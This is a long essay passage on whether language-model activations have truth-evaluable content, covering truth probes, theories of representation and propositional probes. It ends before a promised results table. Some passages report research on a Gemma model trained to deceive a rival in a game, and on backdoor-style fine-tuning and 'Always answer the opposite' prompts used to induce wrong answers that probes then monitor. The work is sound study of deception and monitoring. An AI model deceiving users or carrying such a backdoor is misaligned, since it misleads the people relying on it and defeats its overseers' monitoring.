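# Truth Conditions and Conflict in the Internal Representations of Language Models

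## Activations, probes and truth conditions

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what those numbers stand for. Some train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the numbers alone whether the model is processing a true or false sentence. When the probe does well, they may report that the model "believes" some sentences and "disbelieves" others. Whether they are right depends partly on how a physical state can be about anything at all and what more it needs to be a belief, questions that philosophers worked on long before language models existed.

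Suppose a prompt states that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks a model for the capital of France. The model answers "New York", but a truth probe applied to the numbers it computes for the sentence "New York is the capital of France" outputs "false". The prompt comes from Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026). *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* recovered both "Paris" and "New York" from the inner states of models in this situation. The paper used no truth probe, so the probe's output is an addition to its example.

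This reading is possible but probably not the usual one for a falsehood in a prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote persuasive prompts to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B go along with false claims. Truth probes then mostly classified those claims as true, except for the most egregious ones, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. The claim that France's capital is in America would presumably be another exception.

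What would justify saying that this model holds two contradictory contents, that New York is the capital of France and that it is not? The evidence is a word in the model's output and a number from the probe, a second, much smaller program. Both could also be explained without any contradiction. Perhaps the model was only reporting what the BBC had supposedly said, and the probe was responding to how odd the sentence is.

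### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and runs each token's vector through a small neural network (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). In "New Orleans is in", for example, the vector for "in" can take up information from the three words before it. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. A good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

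Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Earlier layers write features into parts of this stream, and later layers read them. *Talking Heads* traced this process in two language models. An activation is the vector in the stream for one token at one layer, and it usually contains thousands of numbers.

A model with eighty layers produces 1,600 activations for a twenty-token prompt, so "the" activation for a sentence depends on which token and layer a researcher chooses. Slocum and colleagues read the activation at the final token at layer 35. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, appended "Yes" or "No" to a question and read the activation at that token after every layer.

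A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The model computes its activations afresh on every run.

### The linear probe

A linear probe takes an activation h and returns

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a single number. The sigmoid maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) fits one probe of this form at each layer of a model.

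To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences with a label y, 1 for true and 0 for false, run each through the model and save an activation h. They then adjust w and b to lower the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when p is close to y. Training the probe does not change the language model. The probe receives only h, not the sentence, which Herrmann and Levinstein compare to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

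The activations below are invented. They have only two dimensions, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose that training on the first four sentences gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

| Sentence | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Rome is the capital of Italy | true | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
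| Madrid is the capital of Italy | false | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| New York is the capital of France (after the BBC prompt) | not in training | (0.5, 3) | −3 | 0.05 |

The probability is exactly 0.5 wherever w·h + b = 0. In two dimensions this is a straight line, with the true sentences on one side and the false ones on the other. The vector w is a truth direction, pointing across the line towards the true side. The New York sentence falls well on the false side, which is all that "the probe reads the sentence as false" means.

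The value p = 0.05 for the New York sentence is not the model's degree of confidence that New York is the capital, because p depends on the scale of w and b. Doubling both keeps every sentence on the same side of the line but lowers this p to about 0.002. It also lowers the training loss, since the line already separates the four training sentences perfectly. Training would keep increasing w and b if researchers did not set a penalty on large weights. The formula also returns a value for any vector, including those that no sentence in the table produced. For example, it returns 0.27 for (0, 0).

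### What a state can be true of

Philosophers distinguish the thing that does the representing from what it represents. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, calls the first the vehicle and the second the content, and illustrates them with an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine cause a third. Under a suitable mapping, the first two stand for 2 and 3, and the third for 5. The numbers are the content of these states and don't cause anything. In a transformer, the vehicle is an activation pattern such as (0.5, 3), and the later layers operate on that pattern rather than on its content, such as France.

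On Egan's definition, a state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, so that there is some condition under which it is accurate. A state with content can therefore misrepresent. For example, if an inner state means *cat* and a large rat triggers it on a dark night, the state misrepresents the rat. A state without content can't be accurate or inaccurate. In the opening case, if some activation has the content that New York is the capital of France, it misrepresents France. If the activation has no content, the only false thing in the case is the sentence in the prompt.

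Propositions are the contents that sentences express, and they are true or false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo's "La terra si muove" and the English "the earth moves" express the same proposition. A proposition's truth conditions are the ways the world would have to be for it to be true. For this one, the earth would have to move. A proposition could not have had different truth conditions, although the string of letters that expresses it could have meant something else. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions two accounts of what a proposition is, a structure built from concepts or a set of possible worlds. On both accounts, a proposition is true or false depending on what the world is like.

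A proposition is distinct from the attitudes people take towards it, so one person can fear what another hopes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form of a propositional attitude as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true and be guided by it. A belief ought to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Supposition differs from both. A model that works out what to answer on the supposition that New York is the capital has a state with that content, but it need not believe that New York is the capital.

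Attitudes also differ in whether they are currently active. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers calls such a belief, which is inactive but ready for use, dispositional, and calls a judgement that someone is making right now occurrent. He proposes that in a neural network, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and weights the dispositional ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, if beliefs are inner representations, a stored content becomes occurrent when something activates it, for example by bringing it into working memory.

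In the opening case, the BBC prompt does not change the model's weights. If the model had a dispositional belief that Paris is the capital before the prompt, then on Chalmers's account of where such beliefs are stored, it still has that belief while it answers "New York". A contradiction could therefore be between a stored state and an active one, or between two states active in the same run. A probe reads activations, so it can provide direct evidence only about active states. We have to infer what the model has stored from its behavior and activations across many different prompts.

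### The label on the probe

An experimenter calls w and b a "truth probe" because of how the training sentences were sorted. Any content belongs to the activation and does not come from the name. In the table above, the sentences labelled true are also the ones that a helpful assistant would assert. If the labels in the second column were "would assert" and "would not assert" instead, training would produce exactly the same probe.

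Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which this matters. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit always equals the answer the game prescribes, so a probe fitted to those trials is both a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe. On rival trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite. Jayabahu fitted a probe to ally trials at the final layer of a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive the rival every time, then tested it on pairs of rival trials, one with bit 1 and one with bit 0. The probe gave the trial with bit 1 the higher score in only about 0.6 percent of pairs, so it tracked the prescribed answer almost perfectly instead of the truth. A truth probe fitted to both kinds of trial ranked the same rival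 activations without error, which shows that the true bit could still be decoded from them. Jayabahu does not claim that this result settles whether the model believed the bit or used it.

A probe's label can also stop matching the state it detects during ordinary conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a "factuality" probe on plain questions, then told the model that it was opposite day and added two example exchanges with inverted answers. The probe then classified the false answers as "factual". They keep the term in scare quotes and suggest that the probe may have tracked something closer to what the model treats as the correct way to behave.

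The direction a probe finds also depends on the wording of its training prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, looked for a direction that shows whether a model registers that it is being tested, using 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the items, were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of about 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees, although every pair was meant to pick out the same concept. Noël computed the directions as differences between average activations, rather than by fitting a classifier, and did not study truth. But researchers construct some truth directions the same way, and there is no obvious reason why those would be less sensitive to wording.

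### Four questions about one answer

So the reading "false" in the opening case leaves nearly everything to settle, and it helps to settle it in order.

The probe shows that one can predict a label from the activation, but this does not establish that the activation represents anything. Chalmers records the standard objection that "correlations are cheap", and theories of content therefore require more, usually a condition on what causes the state or how the system uses it.

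Even if the activation represents something, its content may not be something that can be true or false. A researcher who decodes "New York" from an activation may have found a state that represents only a city, and a city is neither true nor false. The contradiction requires a state that represents New York as the capital of France.

Whether the model believes that content is a further question. *Are language models rational?* (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but still treats it as an open problem whether any of them are beliefs, because other kinds of representational state are not held to the same standard of correctness. Herrmann and Levinstein propose deciding this by accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" more broadly, for any representation of a concept that emerges in response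 to the input, whether or not the model takes anything to be true. In that sense, "Paris" and "New York" both count as beliefs.

Two contents conflict only if they can't both be true. Suppose the answer "New York" came from a state with the content that, according to the BBC, New York is the capital of France, while the probe picked up a state with the content that New York is not the capital. These can both be true, and a person who believed both would just think the BBC was wrong. For a conflict, the first content would have to be that New York is the capital, without the "according to the BBC". Even then, the model would contradict itself only if it believed both contents, since two sentences in a prompt can conflict when nobody believes either.

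## When an activation pattern represents something

In machine learning, people often call any activation vector a "representation." Philosophers of cognitive science use the word to explain behavior, as when they say that a system managed a task because it represented some property and would have failed otherwise. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that many explanations of language models rely on this stronger sense. The claim that a model misrepresents France also relies on it, because being an activation isn't enough to make a vector right or wrong about France.

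Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it either, because a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But if a machine at a concert fills the hall with smoke and someone calls the fire brigade, only the caller has made a mistake.

### The horse and the cow at dusk

Informational accounts define content in terms of probability. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. Such information can't be false. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of p. The state can then occur when p is false, but the definition doesn't make this an error.

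Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow at dusk. Intuitively, the state means "horse" and the animal has mistaken the cow for one. But the state correlates better with "horse or cow at dusk". If a state means whatever it correlates with best, this one means "horse or cow at dusk", and the animal has made no error. We could explain away any other apparent error in the same way, by adding its cause to the content. This is the disjunction problem, and a theory of content has to solve it to allow for misrepresentation.

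Dretske's solution was that a state's content is fixed by the end of a learning period, so errors can occur only after that. The usual objection is that a cow at dusk would also have triggered the state during learning, if one had appeared, so the state carried only the disjunctive information even then. For a language model, the learning period would be training, and the training text contains many falsehoods.

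Probes measure information in the looser sense. Harding uses the mutual information between a label Z and the activations h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss on new sentences is evidence of a lot of information. Suppose the truth probe from the earlier table did as well on a large new set, half of it true, as on its four training sentences. Its average loss would be 0.155 bits. The uncertainty about a fifty-fifty label is 1 bit, so the activations would carry at least 0.845 bits about whether a sentence is true. If a helpful assistant would assert exactly the true sentences in the set, the activations would carry just as much information about what an assistant would assert. This is the disjunction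 problem again, with truth in place of the horse.

Activation patterns easily meet the informational condition. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could use its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But they point out that a powerful probe might recover the moves from the activations and work out the board from them, even if the model had not done so.

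### Causes, structures, functions and uses

On causal accounts, a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. This explains why a photograph shows one identical twin and not the other, although it resembles both. To allow for error, the account has to separate the right causes from the wrong ones. Stampe counts only what the state would correlate with under optimal conditions, which presumably exclude dim light. Fodor proposes that the wrong causes produce the state only because the right ones do. A mule painted to look like a zebra can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it. Zebras would trigger the concept even if painted mules did not, so the concept means "zebra" and applying it to the mule is an error.

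Cats affect a text-only model only indirectly, by causing people to write about them. The text then causes activations. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that this chain may be enough for the activations to represent cats, and that causal accounts have to allow for indirect links anyway. A barometer, for example, represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. A drop in air pressure causes both. Fodor's test, however, seems to give the unwelcome result that the activation means the word "cat" rather than the animal. If the word no longer set off the activation, cats would no longer affect it either. But if people stopped writing about real cats, the word would still set it off. The activation's link to cats therefore depends on its link to the word, and not the other way around.

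On structural accounts, a set of states represents a domain if the relations among the states mirror those in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The states misrepresent when their relations don't match those in the domain the system is dealing with. A map of France that puts Lyon north of Paris is still a map of France, but an inaccurate one.

Researchers have found many such structures in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2, and Abdou and colleagues found that activations for color words differ in roughly the way the colors do. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that correspondences like these can arise by chance. For example, distances in the activation space of a frog's neurons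 might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Williams therefore asks whether later processing responds to the internal structure, and whether the system's success depends on how well the structure matches the domain.

There is some evidence that processing does respond. When Merullo and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Poland, they found that certain layers added a vector to an activation that would otherwise have produced "Poland", and the model then answered "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to an activation for "China" could produce "Beijing". The intervention did nothing in 37 percent of cases. It is harder to show that success depends on the match with the world. The activations for color words might mirror how people use those words, and that usage might mirror the colors. A model that only had to predict text would then succeed because its activations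 matched usage, and their match with the colors would be a side effect.

In teleosemantic accounts, a state's function determines what it represents. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait persists. Hearts also make noise, but their function is to pump blood because pumping kept animals alive. Evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion makes them fire without an edge. An animal's predator detector can still mean "predator" even if most of its alarms are false, because the occasional correct alarm saved the animal's ancestors. Responding to the cow at dusk is an error if responding to such cows did nothing to preserve the mechanism.

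This narrows the disjunction problem but does not fully remove it. According to Neander, a toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving things. Shea describes the frog's task as catching flies, or something nutritious. An animal that snaps at a dark moving pellet has therefore perceived it correctly on Neander's account but failed at its task on Shea's. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the training of language models as a form of selection, because it retains the weights that reduce the loss. They don't think it matters that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random. Whether an activation pattern is about cats or the word "cat" then depends on which of the two explains why training kept it.

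On use-based accounts, including conceptual role semantics, a state's content depends on what the system does with it. Roughly, a state means "and" if the system moves from "A and B" to A and to B, and from the two together back to "A and B". Next-token training is well suited to teaching such roles because text is full of them. Error is harder to explain on these accounts. If every use of a state helped determine its content, a bad inference would give the state a different content instead of counting as a mistake, so a defender has to specify which uses count. A role inside the model also doesn't determine whether "Paris" refers to Paris or to another city with the same place in a similar network of relations. The two remedies Harding describes are adding a causal theory of reference, as Pavlick does, and counting roles that extend beyond the model into the world.

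All these accounts explain content in physical terms. Some philosophers think this is impossible, because representation is primitive or depends on conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein set such views aside, since it is hard to say whether an AI could meet their requirements for representation.

### Testing for information, use and misrepresentation

Researchers can test a model without first choosing among these accounts. Harding takes three conditions that many of the accounts share and turns each into an experiment. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding calls these conditions building blocks for a theory rather than a definition.

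To test for information, the experimenter trains a probe and checks that it succeeds on new inputs. The vehicle of this information is the whole pattern of activations across inputs. A single vector, like a single message, is informative only to someone who can decode it.

To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter removes it, leaves everything else alone and looks at the output. In the invented table from the previous section, the activation for the Paris sentence was (2, 1), and the probe returned 0.88. Moving the activation to (1.2, 1.4) puts it on the dividing line, where the probe returns 0.5. A second probe might read along the direction (1, 2) to tell whether the sentence is about France. Its score is 4 both before and after the move, so the edit preserves that information. The model then continues running from the altered activation. If its task is to judge whether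 the sentence is true, and its output goes from a confident "yes" to an even split between "yes" and "no", it was using the information that was removed.

The output has to get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both probabilities closer to 50 percent. If the model instead switched to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were", its performance might also fall, but the experimenter would have disturbed something other than grammatical number.

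The model may not read its activations the way the probe does. Harding therefore requires the intervention to raise the uncertainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. In practice, an experimenter can only train and check several. If the intervention doesn't change what the model reads, a property will look unused even though the model uses it. The intervention may also damage a neighboring property, which can make the tested property look used when it isn't. Comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size helps detect such damage.

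The test for misrepresentation corrects the information instead of removing it. Suppose a model wrongly judges "Canberra is the capital of Australia" to be false, and its activation is (0.5, 2), on the false side of the line. The experimenter moves the activation to (2.1, 1.2), which is equally far from the line on the true side and leaves the second probe's score at 4.5. If the model now gives the right answer, that is evidence that the original activation misrepresented the sentence as false. Harding instead imagines that BERT, an earlier language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. If it does so because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb, correcting the part of speech should raise the probability that it assigns to "grammatical".

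In the Canberra case, a direction that simply made the model say "yes" would also pass the test. The experimenter could guard against this by also asking whether the sentence is false. If the direction represents truth, the same shift should then produce a "no". All of these tests also assume a standard for better and worse outputs. Harding stipulates the task, and so the standard, to avoid settling whether models represent the world beyond text. A successful correction therefore shows a misrepresentation relative to a task, and whether the content concerns France or sentences about France depends on what the task really is.

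### Content as a role in a computation

Another approach begins with a hypothesis about the steps of a model's computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small circuit that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One part checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if the two checks give the same result. A neural network can carry out this computation without having one unit that performs the first check. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both 0 only if x₁ = x₂, so the two units together perform the check.

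To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 0, 1, 0, 0. The first two inputs differ and the last two match, so the output should stand for 0. The experimenter then replaces the values of the two hidden units with those from a run on 1, 1, 0, 0. If the pair plays that role, the output should now stand for 1. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if, under a fixed translation between the two, interventions on the network always have the effects that the circuit predicts. Because of its place in the circuit, the pair represents the first two inputs as matching. It can also misrepresent them, as it does in the altered run, where it represents a match although the first two inputs are 0 and 1.

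How much this establishes depends on which translations one allows. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and has no variable for whether the last two match. One can still recover that fact by comparing the final answer with the first check, so there is a translation that turns this circuit into the original one. If every translation counted, both circuits would represent whether the last two inputs match. Geiger and colleagues warn that allowing loose translations would justify too many claims about representation, and a large language model offers far more translations. Even a strict translation may link internal states only to features of the input, as it does here, and a language model's input is text.

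### Are the states only about tokens?

The argument that a text-only model's states are about nothing but tokens has three premises:

1. A state represents only what it carries information about and what training kept it for.
2. The model's inputs, outputs and training data are all text, and next-token training changes the weights only according to which token came next.
3. The truth of a text makes no difference to those changes, except that it may affect which texts are common.

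It seems to follow that the states' only function is to track text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears of it for a while, so people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that completes the sentence with "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland but still predicts the next token correctly, so next-token training would not discourage that answer.

Bender and Koller support the conclusion with a thought experiment. A brilliant octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people messaging over it, without ever encountering the things they write about. When the other islander mentions coconuts, the octopus can send a sensible reply, but intuitively it has no way of representing coconuts. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm intuition about the case, but they suggest that a sufficiently capable octopus might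 form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

They also object to inferring the mechanism from the training goal. Tracking the world can be a way to predict text, since some grasp of physics helps to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet it produced neurons that represent edges. Othello-GPT seems to be an artificial example of this. Nanda and colleagues changed a tile in its activations from "yours" to "mine", and its predicted moves changed to fit the new board. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features that respond to the same concept in English, French and Chinese, so these features do not stand for particular words.

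A sceptic can still say that these activation patterns represent a disjunction of words. The moves so far determine the Othello board, so a state that seems to represent the board might equally represent the move list. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are essentially a grammar, and cite evidence that Othello-GPT relies partly on a patchwork of heuristics. The objection to inferring a model's mechanism from its training goal succeeds. But it shows only that next-token training can produce states about the world, not that any given state is one of them.

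Another reply is that models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned the word from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can acquire reference in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen argue similarly that a model's words refer because the model belongs to the right sort of linguistic community. Williams points out, however, that people constantly write about things that are absent, fictional or false, so a word's occurrence is a poor sign of the thing it refers to. Humans can also connect some of their words to things they have perceived, while a text-only model depends on testimony for everything.

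Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that inherited links are not enough and that a state must also have the function of carrying information about the world. In their view, linking a vector to images or other words only postpones the problem, because the images and words need a link to the world too. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the link to the world is what matters but considers the problem unsolved.

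The function could come from later training, if judges compare pairs of responses for factual accuracy and the training then makes the preferred responses more likely. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, such training selects internal states because they track the facts, so the second premise is false of most chatbots. Grindrod objects that such a marginal procedure can't determine whether a model has meaning, since models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't matter, since simple organisms have states with content and a complicated system might have none.

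A more serious worry is that judges reward answers they believe. If they had not heard about Kraków, they would prefer "Warsaw". Training might then select states that track what judges take to be the capital, and the disjunction problem would return. A teleosemanticist can reply that judges are usually right about capitals, which explains why the states are useful. The worry is weaker for the robot-control models that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in a later blog post, because their success depends on what happens to physical objects.

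*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the same words can express different propositions on different occasions, so only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can settle what they mean. It claims that language models lack the necessary attitudes because text alone gives them no information about the things that words stand for. Defenders of inherited reference and acquired functions deny this last step. Whether a model's outputs have meaning is also a separate question from whether its activations have content. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a comparison with someone who recites French sentences phonetically. It may be unclear whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but the person still has beliefs.

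### Identical activations, different truth conditions

Externalism is the view that a state's content depends partly on things outside the system, such as its history or its community. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended externalism about AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argued that a system's program and internal states don't determine what it represents, and that theories of content made for humans need to be made more abstract to apply to machines.

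Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an extreme case, "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. The two models compute the same activations for every prompt. But training selected only the trained model's states for a purpose, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account Swamp LLM's states represent nothing.

In a variant, the duplicate is trained only on next-token prediction and by luck ends up with the same weights as a model that was also trained for accuracy. Suppose Poland then moves its capital to Kraków. If next-token training confers only functions about text, the activation behind "Warsaw" in the model trained for accuracy could represent that Warsaw is Poland's capital, while the same activation in the duplicate could represent that "Warsaw" is the likely next word. The first content would be false and the second true, although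 the vectors are identical. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open that next-token training alone could give the duplicate some content about the world.

The same activation can have different truth conditions in two models, even if both models represent the world. Imagine two planets whose inhabitants write the same texts, each about their own "Paris" and "France". Models trained on these texts in the same way could end up with the same weights. On a causal account, an activation that represents Paris as the capital of France would be about a different city in each model. If one planet's Paris then stopped being the capital, the activation would misrepresent the facts on that planet but not on the other.

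One objection is that a difference in content that makes no difference to behavior can't explain behavior. Both models give the same answer to every prompt, and a prediction based on their weights would be the same for both. An externalist can grant this and say that content instead explains why the answers succeed or fail. On either view, a probe returns the same number for both planets' models, because it receives only the activation. If externalists are right, even a perfect map of the computation would not reveal which Paris an activation is about. Determining that would also require knowing where the training text came from and what the training rewarded.

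## From representing a thing to representing that something is so

An activation that represents only Paris can occur at the wrong moment, for example while the model reads about Lyon. But it can't be true or false, because it doesn't represent Paris as being any particular way. A contradiction in the BBC case requires contents that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so it matters what a network has to add to a representation of Paris to represent a claim like that.

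### What "Paris" lacks

Frege held that at least one part of a thought must be incomplete ("unsaturated", or predicative), because otherwise the parts would not hold together. Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, explains this idea in terms of functions. The predicate "is the capital of France" stands for a function that returns True for Paris and False for Lyon. "Paris, Lyon" contains no such part, so it is only a list. Russell instead built propositions from objects and properties, which raises the question of how a proposition made of Paris and the property of being France's capital differs from a list of the two. A common answer is that the proposition consists of the object's having the property. False propositions are a problem for this answer, because Lyon doesn't have the property but "Lyon is the capital of France" still expresses a proposition.

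The same problem arises in practice for neural networks. To represent what "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" means, a network needs states for the two people and the two jobs. It also needs a link, which researchers call binding, that connects Greg to "nurse" rather than to "physicist".

Binding a predicate to a subject is enough to produce content that is true or false. A mistake also requires a commitment that the predicate is true of the subject, which a mere supposition lacks. Greenberg, in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, points out that people use some maps to describe how things are and others, such as an urban planner's, to show how they should be. If a map of each kind shows a tram line along the river where there is none, both have the same content and neither fits the town, but only the map offered as a description is in error.

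### Features and maps

Sparse autoencoders, currently a popular way to find concepts in a model, are small networks that re-encode an activation as a much longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero. Chalmers discusses one for Claude 3 Sonnet that has 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. One unit responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge. The unit seems to represent the concept of the bridge, and a concept, like the word "Paris", is neither true nor false.

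Some single features may represent that something is so, because their position supplies a subject. An edge-detecting neuron responds to one part of the visual field, so its firing can mean that there is an edge there. Another unit in Claude seems to mark unsafe code, and its activity on a particular line could mean that the line is unsafe. But by the same reasoning, the bridge unit could mean that the passage is about the bridge, which is a claim about the passage rather than the bridge. A unit that is active when Claude flatters someone need not have any content, since a person can flatter without thinking about flattery.

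A set of active features does not amount to a proposition either. In Chalmers's example, the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the content is "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding a feature for negation would distinguish these two, but it would not distinguish "Kill the weeds and don't kill the roses" from "Kill the roses and don't kill the weeds". Those instructions activate the same features and differ only in which plant the negation applies to.

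Map-like states are harder to classify. Camp discusses Crane's argument that truth is all or nothing while accuracy comes in degrees, so a picture can be accurate but not true. Camp accepts the contrast but replies that we do call maps true, and that we often judge books, which consist of sentences, by their accuracy. Suppose a model's activations for French and Swiss cities form a map that is right except that it puts Lyon 80 kilometers too far north. The map is fairly accurate. It correctly places Lyon south of Paris but wrongly places it north of Geneva, so we can extract both true and false propositions from it. Calling the whole map "false" would hide how much of it is right.

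If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, the map has propositional content, since it fits some worlds and not others. Camp thinks this makes the question trivial, because nearly every picture would have propositional content too. Camp is interested in how the parts of a representation combine, and they combine differently in maps than in sentences. Moving Lyon on a map changes its distance from every other city at once, whereas a list of sentences about distances would need many separate corrections.

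One also has to know which relations in a map represent something. Greenberg describes a map on which two landmarks look close together although a steep slope separates them. The map is still accurate, because it represents only horizontal distance. Similarly, distances between activations might represent geography along two directions and nothing along the thousands of others. Whether two maps conflict also depends on how much precision is required. Two maps that put Lyon at points ten kilometers apart can't both be perfectly accurate, but they may agree on everything anyone uses them for.

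### Decoding who is a nurse

Early attempts to decode whole propositions started from a list of candidates. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas gave BART and T5 stories about beakers of colored liquid. For each beaker, they averaged the activations at the words that introduced it, and a classifier picked the beaker's final state from all the possible ones. Success shows that the activations contain enough information to determine which proposition is true in the story, but not that the model combined the proposition's parts. The classifier could do some of the combining itself, much as a powerful probe might work out an Othello board from the moves.

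*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead looks for how the model itself combines them. It builds on Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the activation for a name or an attribute is roughly the sum of two vectors. One identifies the word, and the other, the binding vector, is similar for words that belong together. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", swapping the binding vectors of "Alice" and "Bob" makes the model answer that Alice lives in Peru.

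To locate the part of activation space that contains binding vectors, Feng and colleagues first moved the vectors of both people to their midpoint, and did the same for the two countries. This left the model at chance on who lived where, with a probability of 0.5 for the right answer. They then looked for small changes to a name and a country that would together restore the right answer. If F(x, y) is the probability of the right answer after adding x to the name's activation and y to the country's, the matrix of second derivatives ∇ₓ∇ᵧF shows which pairs of directions affect that probability in combination. In passages about three people, swapping only the 50 most important of its 5,120 dimensions between two names swapped the model's answers about them, while swapping random dimensions either had no useful effect or changed the names as well.

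A propositional probe then works in three steps:

1. For each kind of word (names, countries, jobs and foods), a simple probe checks every token. It has one direction for each possible value, such as "nurse", and returns the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation. If no product exceeds a threshold, it returns nothing.
2. For each attribute found, the method compares its activation with that of every name. It keeps only the 50 binding dimensions, weights them by importance and takes the dot product.
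3. It pairs the attribute with the name that scores highest and outputs a proposition.

With invented two-dimensional binding vectors, already weighted, the comparison for Greg and Laura might look like this.

| | Greg (2, 0) | Laura (−1, 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | −0.5 | WorksAs(Greg, nurse) |
| physicist (−0.5, 1.5) | −1 | 3.5 | WorksAs(Laura, physicist) |

Feng and colleagues tested the method on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage gave the country, job and favorite food of two people, six propositions in all. They built the probes from template sentences and also tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each fact.

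They also tried to make the model answer wrongly, in one test by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the passage. In another, they trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages, as an attacker might do to create a backdoor. The table gives the share of passages with all six propositions right and, after the slash, the average overlap with the correct set. The overlap is the number of propositions in both sets divided by the number in either, so one wrong food gives 5/7, or 0.71.

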